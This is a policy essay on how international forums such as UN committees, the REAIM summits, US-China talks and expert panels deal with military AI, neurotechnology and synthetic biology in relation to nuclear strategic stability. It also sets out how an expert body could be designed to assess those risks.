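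In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (A/80/237), a 17-page report covering seven fields, from drones to new materials. In seven paragraphs on AI, he lists its military uses, including decision support, drone swarms and the sorting of intelligence, and warns about biased or unrepresentative data. He does not discuss AI in nuclear warning or command, or use the phrase "strategic stability" anywhere in the report.

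Guterres is more specific about biology. He warns that AI design tools may let someone develop biological agents that evade export controls, and that language models may reduce the training a weapons programme needs. He also mentions laboratories that customers operate remotely, and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. He cites work from January 2024 on company tests of whether language models help with biological weapons, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both tightened their safeguards by the time he published.

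Guterres does not devote a section to neurotechnology. His closest remark is about devices that imitate some functions of the brain, which are a new kind of computer rather than a way to read or alter the nervous system.

The UN Secretary-General's most useful recommendation is that governments identify forums for discussing how technologies combine, though he does not suggest which. He writes that governments have discussed individual technologies in many forums but have paid less attention to their combination. He also encourages treaty members to set up science and technology review mechanisms, such as the one under negotiation for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) describes a separate exercise in which his outside advisers tried to assess how science might change international security by 2045.

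The UN disarmament office had until 31 August 2026 to issue the next edition of the science report. In March the office had not started on it, according to *Action 27(e)*, a UN page that tracks such promises.

### Votes on military AI and nuclear command

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a second resolution, on AI in the military domain. The Assembly first adopted a version in 2024, with American support. The 2025 version called for a three-day meeting of governments, and the Assembly passed it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). In the committee, the United States voted against the 2025 version, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. All of these countries except Burundi have nuclear weapons. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia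 Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

Mexico and others proposed a narrower resolution, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of nuclear use. Japan Broadcasting Corporation's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) describes the sponsors' concern that a technical fault in AI could lead to accidental nuclear use. The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

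Every nuclear-weapon state voted against resolution 80/23 or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The 118 states that supported the resolution therefore have very few, if any, of the nuclear command systems it addresses.

Most nuclear-armed states have already said that humans will control nuclear use, so their opposition probably has less to do with the principle than with the Assembly's involvement. A nuclear power that votes for such a resolution accepts that the Assembly has some standing to discuss how that state's nuclear command works, and next year's resolution may go further. RSIS nevertheless sees the resolution as a platform for continuing talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more guarded and points to rivalry, uneven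 commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States, to discuss AI in the military domain. The meeting was the first of its kind under the UN, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Speakers mostly discussed conventional war, including the Maven system that American forces had used to help find targets in Iran. Many worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and make unintended escalation more likely. Some raised nuclear command, and many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

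They agreed much less about what to do. Proposals ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. The participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador asked governments to think about next steps before the autumn.

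The First Committee returned to the subject in October. India told it that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan warned that armies already use AI to identify targets. So India and Pakistan, whose missiles can reach each other in minutes, were both willing to discuss AI in a public forum. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, as PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports.

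Other UN work on AI deliberately avoids weapons. In November the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told RIA Novosti that the text was "depoliticised". The resolution explicitly excludes military use, as does the mandate of the scientific panel whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes the vote). This makes AI easier to discuss but leaves out most of what matters to strategic stability.

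### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and academics. The hosts ask governments to endorse a voluntary text at the end. No state can veto the text, because those that object can only decline to endorse it.

| Summit | Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
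|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | No |

The Hague text was vague enough for both the United States and China to accept. It called for responsible use of military AI but gave little detail about what that required. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier.

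The Seoul text is the most relevant to nuclear weapons. Its signatories agreed to keep humans in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, using wording that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had adopted in 2022. They also said that AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text.

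At A Coruña the 35 signatories, including Britain, France and Germany, backed clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because each wants responsible limits but fears putting itself at a disadvantage against rivals that accept none. Neither of the two states with the most advanced AI signed, so the signatories had more reason to fear this disadvantage than in 2023. The next summit is in Nairobi in April 2027.

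The fall in endorsements does not necessarily mean that armed forces have become more careless. A government may test its systems thoroughly and still refuse to sign a foreign text, while a signatory may do little to carry it out. But rivals can't see each other's testing. If both the United States and China had signed, each could at least have asked the other how it was keeping its promises.

### UNESCO and the Human Rights Council

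UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, has produced the main international standard on neurotechnology, a recommendation on ethics that its members adopted in Samarkand in November 2025. The members asked governments to protect the privacy of brain data, require informed consent and guard against manipulation. They also advised against non-medical use on children and warned about employers who monitor their staff's brain activity. The recommendation is voluntary and does not cover military use. The United States has given notice that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

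Civilian rules could still have a small effect on security. For example, if a country stopped headset companies from reselling their customers' recordings, a foreign intelligence service would lose one way of obtaining data on officials. But the rules would not help a government find out what its rival's military laboratories were doing.

In 2022 the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, asked its expert advisory committee to study neurotechnology. The committee delivered the study in 2024, and in 2025 the Council asked for guidelines on applying existing human rights to neurotechnology. These rights also apply to soldiers. Freedom of thought, which international law does not let a government suspend even in an emergency, might protect a soldier from an order to wear a device that altered his judgement. But this approach concerns how a state treats people, so it would not give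 a state that fears falling behind in an "enhancement race" the information it needs about its rival's capabilities.

UNIDIR's one-day meeting in 2025 came closer to that question. The organisers wanted a neutral space for examining neurotechnology from the standpoint of arms control, according to UNIDIR's summary, reprinted in Transcend Media Service's *Neurotechnologies and Their Implications for International Peace and Security* (2026). But the meeting was a conference, so no government has to follow it up.

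### What the nuclear powers have promised one another

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have held talks, usually called the P5 process, since 2009. Their officials have compared nuclear doctrines and written a shared glossary of nuclear terms, which matters when the same word means different things in Beijing and Washington. In January 2022 the five leaders jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement mentions neither AI nor biology. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert.

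The United States and China reached their first understanding on AI and nuclear weapons on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that military AI required prudence and responsibility. They did not mention biology in this context.

This promise is narrower than the one France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022, because it covers only the decision and not the actions that inform it. If faulty software reported an attack and a president then ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision, so both countries would have kept the Lima promise even though the software had supplied nearly all the reasons for the launch. The promise does rule out a fully automatic launch system, but as far as anyone outside government can tell, neither country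 had one.

The two countries also cannot verify each other's compliance, because either could secretly connect its launch system to software, or disconnect it before an inspection and reconnect it afterwards. The promise still has value because it gives officers and officials in both countries grounds to object to automation. The US Congress added to those grounds in December 2024 with a law stating that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

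#### The US-China dialogue on AI

In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece first published by Forbes. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

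An incident channel could help with attribution. Suppose an AI system run by an American company breaks into a Chinese military network, and Chinese officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington ordered it. A message calling the break-in an accident would barely change their estimate, because a guilty government would send the same message. Sharing the system's records would be more useful. If an innocent government would hand them over 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 10 per cent of the time, receiving them would lower the estimate to about 11 per cent. The value of the channel therefore depends on whether the two sides agree beforehand what they will share.

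Such an agreement would be hard to reach. At the UN Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority. A channel between two governments avoids the American objection because it gives no authority to an international body, but it does not remove China's suspicion.

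#### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their "peace declaration" repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration set no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce the three arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The Kremlin and Chinese state media published the text, but the White House released nothing that day, according to Daily Sabah.

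According to press accounts, the declaration also covers oil supplies, UN reform and the immunity of state officials from international courts, but not AI or biology. Trump told NBC that he had discussed AI with Xi and that they agreed guardrails were good. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the reaffirmation about nuclear war but said much more than rhetoric was needed. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level, which could let officials raise AI. Before the meeting, Xi linked the prevention of nuclear war to "global strategic stability" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit*, 2026). That phrase is broad enough to include new technology if all three countries want it to.

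| Text | Parties | AI | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement, January 2022 | All five recognised nuclear powers | No | No |
| Lima understanding, November 2024 | China, United States | Yes | No |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | China, United States | Yes | None reported |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | China, Russia, United States | None reported | None reported |

The absence of biology is surprising. American and Russian policies both leave room for a nuclear response to a biological attack, so a disputed outbreak could lead to nuclear war. The nuclear powers could discuss how they would jointly investigate such an outbreak without admitting anything about their laboratories. Bessent's protocol might touch on biology if its purpose is to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, but it would be of little use to a government worried about its rival's research.

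### Unofficial roundtables

Specialists and former officials can discuss things that serving diplomats can't. Their meetings are called track two, or track 1.5 when serving officials also take part in a private capacity. Between 2022 and 2024 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) held four roundtables and several online conferences on AI in nuclear command for people from the five recognised nuclear powers. They also consulted those countries' disarmament ambassadors separately. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) summarises a meeting of political leaders, military officials and AI specialists in Geneva from 4 to 6 December 2024, less than three weeks after Lima.

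They discussed how to put the Lima promise into practice, and went further than Biden and Xi had. Their first principle was that humans should control every nuclear decision, including the assessment of output from decision-support software. A state that uses probabilistic AI to detect threats should have another source of information to compare it with. They also discussed compliance with the laws of war and explainability, meaning operators should be able to understand how the software reached its result.

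The rule about a second source is the most practical of these ideas. As in the earlier warning example, a second source helps only if it is independent, so the rule would have to bar the two sources from sharing a model or training data. Each country could adopt the rule without revealing anything secret, and its own warnings would become more reliable even if its rivals did nothing.

The organisers, who want controls, called transparency ideal but concluded that it would need strong verification, which did not look practical in the short term.

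The summary does not name the participants or record who disagreed, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese or Russian guests accepted the principles. The organisers also placed the project within a manifesto that calls for eliminating all weapons of mass destruction, and one supporter, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stronger controls on AI. These aims don't make the second-source rule a bad one, but they might lead suspicious military officers to think it is.

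The Strategic Foresight Group has since turned to AI risk more generally. In a July 2026 report, it argued that governments were converging on the same four dangers: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over autonomous systems. According to GCSP, the group's proposals include testing models before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. They would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations.

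That threshold suits the largest commercial models but would miss most of the software that might affect nuclear warning. Training a standard image-recognition network takes roughly 10¹⁸ calculations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. The proposed rules would also apply mainly to companies. Governments agree more easily on restricting companies or terrorists than on limiting their own armed forces, so the convergence may be weak evidence of how far China and the United States would go in a nuclear dialogue.

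Unofficial meetings have sometimes changed officials' minds. In the 1960s, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would feed the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed the idea when President Lyndon Johnson raised it in 1967, but Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. One reason was that a race in defences would have been enormously expensive, but the scientists also helped by making the idea familiar before the treaty negotiations.

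### Who is present, how freely they talk, and what they can do

| Forum | Who takes part | Candour | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee | All UN members | Low: mostly prepared public statements | Can commission reports and create expert groups, but can't bind states |
| REAIM | Willing governments, with companies and academics | Moderate | Voluntary principles for those that sign |
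| UNESCO and Human Rights Council | Most states in UNESCO, 47 in the Council | Low to moderate | Civilian standards and human rights guidance |
| P5 process | Five nuclear powers | Potentially high, when relations allow | Can change their own practice if they agree |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Potentially high | Can change their own practice quickly |
| Unofficial roundtables | Invited individuals | Highest, though some guests may follow official lines | None, except through the people they persuade |

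Officials tend to be less candid with larger audiences. An officer who told 193 delegations how a warning system had failed a test would also be telling an enemy how to fool it. The same officer might tell one foreign counterpart that such failures happen, without saying where. Public debate is still useful because it makes governments explain their positions to countries that would suffer from a nuclear war but have no part in the decision to start one.

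A forum's power to act depends mostly on whether its members control the weapons. The presidents of the United States and China could order their forces to keep separate software for satellites and radars, an order that the 118 states supporting a General Assembly resolution cannot give. But an understanding between two countries leaves out India and Pakistan, and it may not outlast the leaders who made it. The P5 process also includes France, Russia and the United Kingdom, but five governments are less likely to agree than two.

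The Assembly's main advantage is that it can create an expert group even if a few states object. In December 2025 it voted 170 to 2 for a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. In the text, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to send the group's report to all members and invites the Conference on Disarmament to consider it. The Conference's consensus rule would have made it hard to start such a study there.

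A majority can produce a report this way, but it can't make the nuclear powers share what they know. For AI, outsiders can at least test commercial models and study published failures. Military neurotechnology is harder to assess because there is little public work to examine, and no official forum in the table deals with its effect on the strategic balance between states.

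## Designing a body to assess the risk

No official body has the job of assessing how AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology together affect strategic stability. A GCSP panel of a geneticist, a computer scientist, a neural engineer and an arms control specialist drew attention to this gap at a session of the 2024 REAIM summit. The panel proposed science and technology review mechanisms in existing treaties, a group of scientific experts, and a shared research centre. Its summary gives each idea only a sentence or two and leaves open who would sit on such a body, who would pay for it and whether it could see secret evidence.

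### Testing the three proposals

A treaty mechanism would already have a legal basis and members. But governments have spent four years designing one for the Biological Weapons Convention and have not yet agreed on it, and each treaty's experts would study only their own class of weapon. The obvious treaty for AI in missile warning is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its 2026 review conference ended without an agreed final document, and negotiators had removed all mention of AI from the draft, as Shaw, Herzog and Potter report in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026). No arms control treaty deals with neural devices.

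The panel suggested the research centre for neurotechnology, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They thought it too early to regulate the field, and hoped a common laboratory would spread the cost and give more countries a part in the research. It might also reduce suspicion a little, since scientists who work together learn roughly what their colleagues can do. But CERN's 1953 convention rules out work for military requirements. A neurotechnology centre with the same rule would reveal nothing about military laboratories, and few governments would admit their rivals to a centre without it. Politics would also affect the centre, as it has CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

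That leaves the group of scientific experts, which needs no treaty and can work across several fields. It also has a famous precedent.

### The seismologists who prepared the test ban

In 1976 the superpowers were still testing nuclear weapons underground. A complete ban looked distant, partly because governments disagreed about whether anyone could detect a secret test. Sweden proposed that scientists study the technical side separately. On 22 July the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts to consider how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025). The members, mostly seismologists, worked out what a worldwide monitoring network would need, while diplomats remained responsible for deciding whether to ban tests.

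The physics of detecting underground explosions was the same for everyone. An explosion sends out fast primary waves and slower secondary ones. If they travel at 6 and 3.5 kilometres a second, each second between their arrivals adds 8.4 kilometres to the distance from the source, and distances from three stations fix its position. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault, so the two usually produce different patterns of waves.

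The group tested its ideas in three trials, each more demanding than the last. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged simple readings such as the arrival times of waves. The second added full recordings of the waves. Conference on Disarmament records show that 34 countries took part between April and June 1991, supplying 42 consecutive days of data from 60 stations. Experimental data centres, including two in Moscow and Washington linked by satellite, processed the results. By May 1996 the third trial had 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-quatrième session* (1996). The group used this trial to check its specifications for the treaty's stations. It also began dropping stations that the planned network would not need and adding ones that it would.

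The group could make progress during a political stalemate because its work was useful with or without a treaty. Each superpower wanted to know about the other's tests, and earthquakes supplied practice signals every day. The group also kept the same people. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, was scientific secretary for all twenty years, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history he wrote with Mykkeltveit and Kværna. When governments negotiated the ban, between 1994 and 1996, they already had a tested design. Ringdal (1996) credited the group with making seismology the best developed of the treaty's four monitoring methods. He was not a neutral judge, but there is other evidence that the method worked. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, a comparison with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War showed that Norway's seismic array had registered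 every test.

Despite good science, the treaty has not entered into force. Its monitoring network operates anyway, and NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists 187 signatories. A group on AI would have much less time, because findings about AI date quickly, whereas the way rock transmits seismic waves has not changed since 1976.

### The UN panel on AI

The closest existing body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

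The United States had turned against the panel by the time the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) gives the vote as 117 to 2, with Russia and China in favour and only Paraguay voting with the United States. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Two Americans still sit on the panel, whose members include citizens of every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

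The panel's members can't discuss nuclear weapons, though. Diplomats tightened the limits as they negotiated the panel's terms of reference. In an early United Nations draft, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the aims of a previous agreement. A later draft applied it to the panel's own activities, and the General Assembly kept that wording. The members have read it strictly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) leaves out military AI and any chemical or biological misuse that concerns the military domain. It covers misuse by terrorists, but lists the actual extent of such misuse among the matters on which the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

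The panel published in July 2026, three months after its first meeting, having held one three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. It could work so quickly because its task is to summarise existing research and its members needed only "broad consensus". The drawback is that readers can't tell which members disagreed with which findings. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

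### Spiez and Asilomar

Switzerland has run a much smaller series of meetings, Spiez CONVERGENCE, since 2014. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, organises it with a security studies centre at ETH Zurich. Scientists, company staff and arms control officials discuss whether new work in chemistry and biology affects the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), written partly by the organisers, reports that some developments turned out to need continuous monitoring while others could safely be dropped from the list. Ruling developments out helps diplomats decide where to spend their limited time.

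The meetings have also brought out evidence that a company might otherwise have kept to itself, or never produced. A talk at the 2021 meeting first alerted arms controllers to the experiment in which drug-discovery software designed nerve agents. Brackmann and colleagues note that an invitation often prompts speakers to consider beforehand how their own research could be misused. But the organisers depend on what speakers choose to tell them, and no government has to respond.

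Shaw and colleagues want something similar for AI, a "missing standing forum" for developers, governments and weapons specialists. Their institute brought together more than 100 such people at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. The secretariat then issued seven principles, including that humans should keep meaningful control over nuclear use. A second conference will follow in April 2027. This "Asilomar process" covers AI in both nuclear and biological weapons, a broader scope than most official forums have, but so far it has produced principles rather than measurements.

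### Why these technologies resist counting

The seismologists could measure signals, and missile inspectors could count launchers. Suppose a state declares 100 launchers but secretly puts extra warheads on 10 of them. An inspector who checks 10 launchers at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Checking 20 raises the chance to 90 per cent. The calculation works because both sides know how many launchers there are and nobody can build another quickly.

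There is no such total for software. An inspector can confirm that a declared program is unchanged by computing its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. This check cannot detect an undeclared program on another computer. Counting the chips in large data centres would help only with the largest models.

In good conditions, some bacteria double in number every 30 minutes, so one cell can become about a million in ten hours. The number of vials in a freezer is therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory could produce next week. Inspectors would learn more from the laboratory's equipment, staff and experimental records, although this evidence is ambiguous.

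Counting neural headsets would be easy but not very informative, because the same model might be in use at a hospital, a games company and a barracks. Its military value would depend on the software and on how it affected the wearer. To judge that, inspectors would need to see soldiers' medical records and perhaps to examine the soldiers. Few armies would agree to this, and the soldiers would also have good reason to object.

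Volpe's "dead zone" argument about biotechnology extends to AI. Shaw and colleagues cite his work with Jane Vaynman, another political scientist, on dual-use technologies that are deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspecting these technologies thoroughly enough to catch cheating would expose many unrelated secrets. An expert body could therefore rarely certify that a state was keeping a promise, but it could assess what is technically possible and identify signs that a dangerous capability is getting closer.

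### Asking experts

Researchers often survey specialists when there is little to measure. Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) did this in *Negative Multiplicity*, for the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH. In autumn 2021 they asked 30 experts 54 questions about each of twelve military technologies. The experts rated each technology's maturity and scored its good and bad effects from 0 to 5. The questions on stability concerned the United States' nuclear relations with Russia and with China.

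| Technology | Arms race stability | Crisis stability |
|---|---|---|
| AI for command, intelligence and surveillance | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| AI for weapons | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens |
| Cognitive enhancement | Weakens | Strengthens |
| Synthetic biology | Weakens | Strengthens |

The finding that synthetic biology strengthens crisis stability is odd. Most of the crisis questions were about command networks, information and decision time, on which a pathogen has little direct bearing, so the result may reflect a small gap between two low scores. The sample for each technology was also smaller than it looks, because experts could skip technologies they didn't know well. The total of about 8,000 scores implies that roughly 14 people scored each one. If their answers to a question had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error on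 the average would be about 0.7 points either way, enough to reverse many close comparisons.

A more serious weakness of the forecasts is that the experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready for use by 2040, the last year the survey asked about. Favaro and colleagues suspect anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned in the question. For most of the technologies, the experts also disagreed more about how mature they were in 2021 than about how mature they would be in 2040. Forecasts normally become less certain further into the future, so the closer agreement about 2040 probably came from scores bunching at the top of the scale. Favaro and colleagues also acknowledge that all 30 experts worked in Western Europe or North America, so a Chinese official could reasonably object that the results may reflect a Western view of the technologies.

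In *Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements*, written for the British think tank BASIC, Spedding (2024) listed 22 technological trends and rated how strongly each could affect nuclear weapons, the verification of treaties, or the conditions in which governments negotiate. His four grades run from "somewhat influential" to "step-change". After interviewing specialists, he concluded that new technology would change the world around nuclear weapons much more than the weapons themselves. He rated brain-computer interfaces "very influential" on negotiating conditions and did not include synthetic biology in his list.

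Each grade describes the effect a trend would have if it reached its full potential, with no estimate of how likely that is. Room-temperature superconductors get the highest grade, although nobody has made one and a widely reported claim in 2023 turned out to be false. Spedding's map is a good way to choose what to study, but a government that treated it as a forecast would spend money on the wrong things.

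### Exercises and trials

Scenario exercises show how people use information. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists met at Snezhinsk, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, to rehearse an inspection under the test ban treaty. According to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, one aim was to find provisions that the two sides might interpret differently. It is much better to discover such ambiguities in an exercise than during a dispute over a real explosion.

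Organisers can rarely run many exercises. If players would make a certain dangerous mistake in one crisis out of ten, organisers who ran five exercises would have a 59 per cent chance of never seeing it. They would need 29 exercises to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Technical trials give the most reliable numbers, as the seismic networks did, but only for the conditions the organisers test. Unlike earthquakes, submarine captains and people running secret laboratories try to avoid detection, so trials may not show how easily they can be found.

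### What each design choice costs

The forums that could host or inspire an assessment differ most in what they can see.

| Forum | Technologies | Nuclear powers present | Access to evidence | Decision rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts (1976–1996) | Seismic monitoring | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia, among others | Data from national stations | Consensus | Trials and station specifications |
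| UN scientific panel on AI | Civilian AI | Citizens of eight of the nine, representing no government | Published research | Broad consensus | Annual report |
| Spiez CONVERGENCE | Chemistry, biology and related computing | By invitation | Whatever speakers present | None needed | Informal advice |
| Asilomar process | AI in nuclear and biological weapons | By invitation | Whatever participants share | Secretariat issues the text | Principles |
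| Biological Weapons Convention mechanism (proposed) | Biology and toxins | Eight of the nine | Mostly published research | Consensus, with minority views | Annual report |
| Conference on Disarmament subsidiary bodies | Any | All nine | Government statements and invited specialists | Consensus | Discussion reports |
| US-China dialogue | AI | Two | Secret records, if both agree | Agreement of both | Private understandings |

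The Conference on Disarmament is the only forum that includes every nuclear-armed state and could take up all three technologies, but its members seldom agree to start work. A new group would have a better chance of starting if the General Assembly created it by majority vote, as it did with the group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, though its founders would still face several difficult choices.

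If the group takes on a broad question, its answers will be general. The UN panel's first report covered seven domains and could give each only a few pages. Narrower questions can be answered more precisely but may miss how technologies interact, which was the GCSP panel's original worry. The group could take one narrow question at a time and use a survey like the Hamburg one to choose the next.

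Members who work for governments know more secrets but are less free to speak. The UN panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government, which makes their findings more believable, but few of them are likely to know how a missile-warning centre operates. A mixed group would have some of both advantages, though people would constantly suspect the officials of steering the other members.

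Access to secret evidence is the hardest problem. If the group uses only published research, anyone can check its work, but it may miss the most important facts. Security clearances would not solve this, since no government will clear its rival's scientists. Each government could instead run the same test on its own secret data and hand over only the result, but the group would have to trust that result. The seismologists had some protection against false reports, because a false report from one country would have contradicted its neighbours' recordings. Companies could run tests for the group in the same way. Several leading AI companies have endorsed the Asilomar process, according to Shaw and colleagues, but endorsing a conference is a much smaller commitment than opening test records.

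A majority vote with written dissent seems the best decision rule for a body that only gives advice. Consensus would encourage members to drop the most controversial points, which are often what governments most need to know. A scientist who signs a dissent contradicting her own government may lose her job or worse, but if she leaves it unsigned, readers cannot judge her expertise and interests.

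Funding also affects independence. The UN panel relies on voluntary contributions, which the Assembly requires to be public. Its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and they can stop paying at any time. Compulsory dues are steadier, but governments have to agree on them first. The group would need only modest sums unless it ran its own sensors. The test ban organisation, which runs sensors, had a budget of $129 million for 2023 (CTBTO, 2023) and employed 340 people in July 2025 (CTBTO, 2025).

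The group also needs time. *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018) observes that a UN group of experts had three meetings in one year for a subject that would take decades. A later group on the subject had four sessions over almost two years, still a short time compared with the seismologists' twenty years. A permanent group keeps its expertise, though it may also find ways to justify its existence.

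Finally, the new group's report needs a response. Nobody has to reply to the UN panel, which presents its findings at an annual dialogue and hears comments from the Assembly. The Assembly could ask governments to reply to the new group in writing within six months. It couldn't force them to, and expecting to reply would give them more reason to lobby the report's authors.

### One question from start to finish

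Suppose the Assembly asks such a group whether AI sensing endangers missile submarines. The group would first have to turn this into a question with a checkable answer. Since an attacker would have to keep contact with the submarines, the group could better ask whether, within ten years, any state could use AI-assisted sensors to follow all of a rival's missile submarines at sea for three days without losing one. The answer depends on the rival, because Britain and France each normally keep one at sea, while the United States keeps several.

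The group might choose 15 members, including acousticians, oceanographers, machine-learning specialists and retired submarine officers, from countries with and without such submarines. An employee of a sonar manufacturer could serve if they disclosed the job. Each member would write down a probability and the reasons for it before the group met, so that the first confident speaker couldn't sway the others. To check for anchoring, the secretariat could ask half the members about 2036 and ask the other half what year, if ever, they expected it to happen.

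They would then read the existing studies, most of which express doubt that submarines will become easy to detect in the open ocean. But Spedding thinks that persistent underwater drones could put missile submarines at risk in choke points, the narrow waters that the submarines have to pass through. The members would therefore assess choke points and the open ocean separately.

Assessors could use a simple model to work out what to measure. Suppose the hunter has the same chance of keeping contact with a submarine in every hour, independent of other hours and other submarines. The hunter must then succeed 72 times in a row to follow one submarine for three days, and 720 times to follow ten for that long.

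| Chance of keeping contact each hour | One submarine followed for three days | All ten followed for three days |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 23% | About 1 in 2 million |
| 99.5% | 70% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 49% |

A small improvement in the hourly figure greatly changes the result, and a country with one submarine at sea is in danger long before a country with ten. The group would therefore need to know the hourly figure, and would gain nothing from debating whether AI "helps" submarine hunters.

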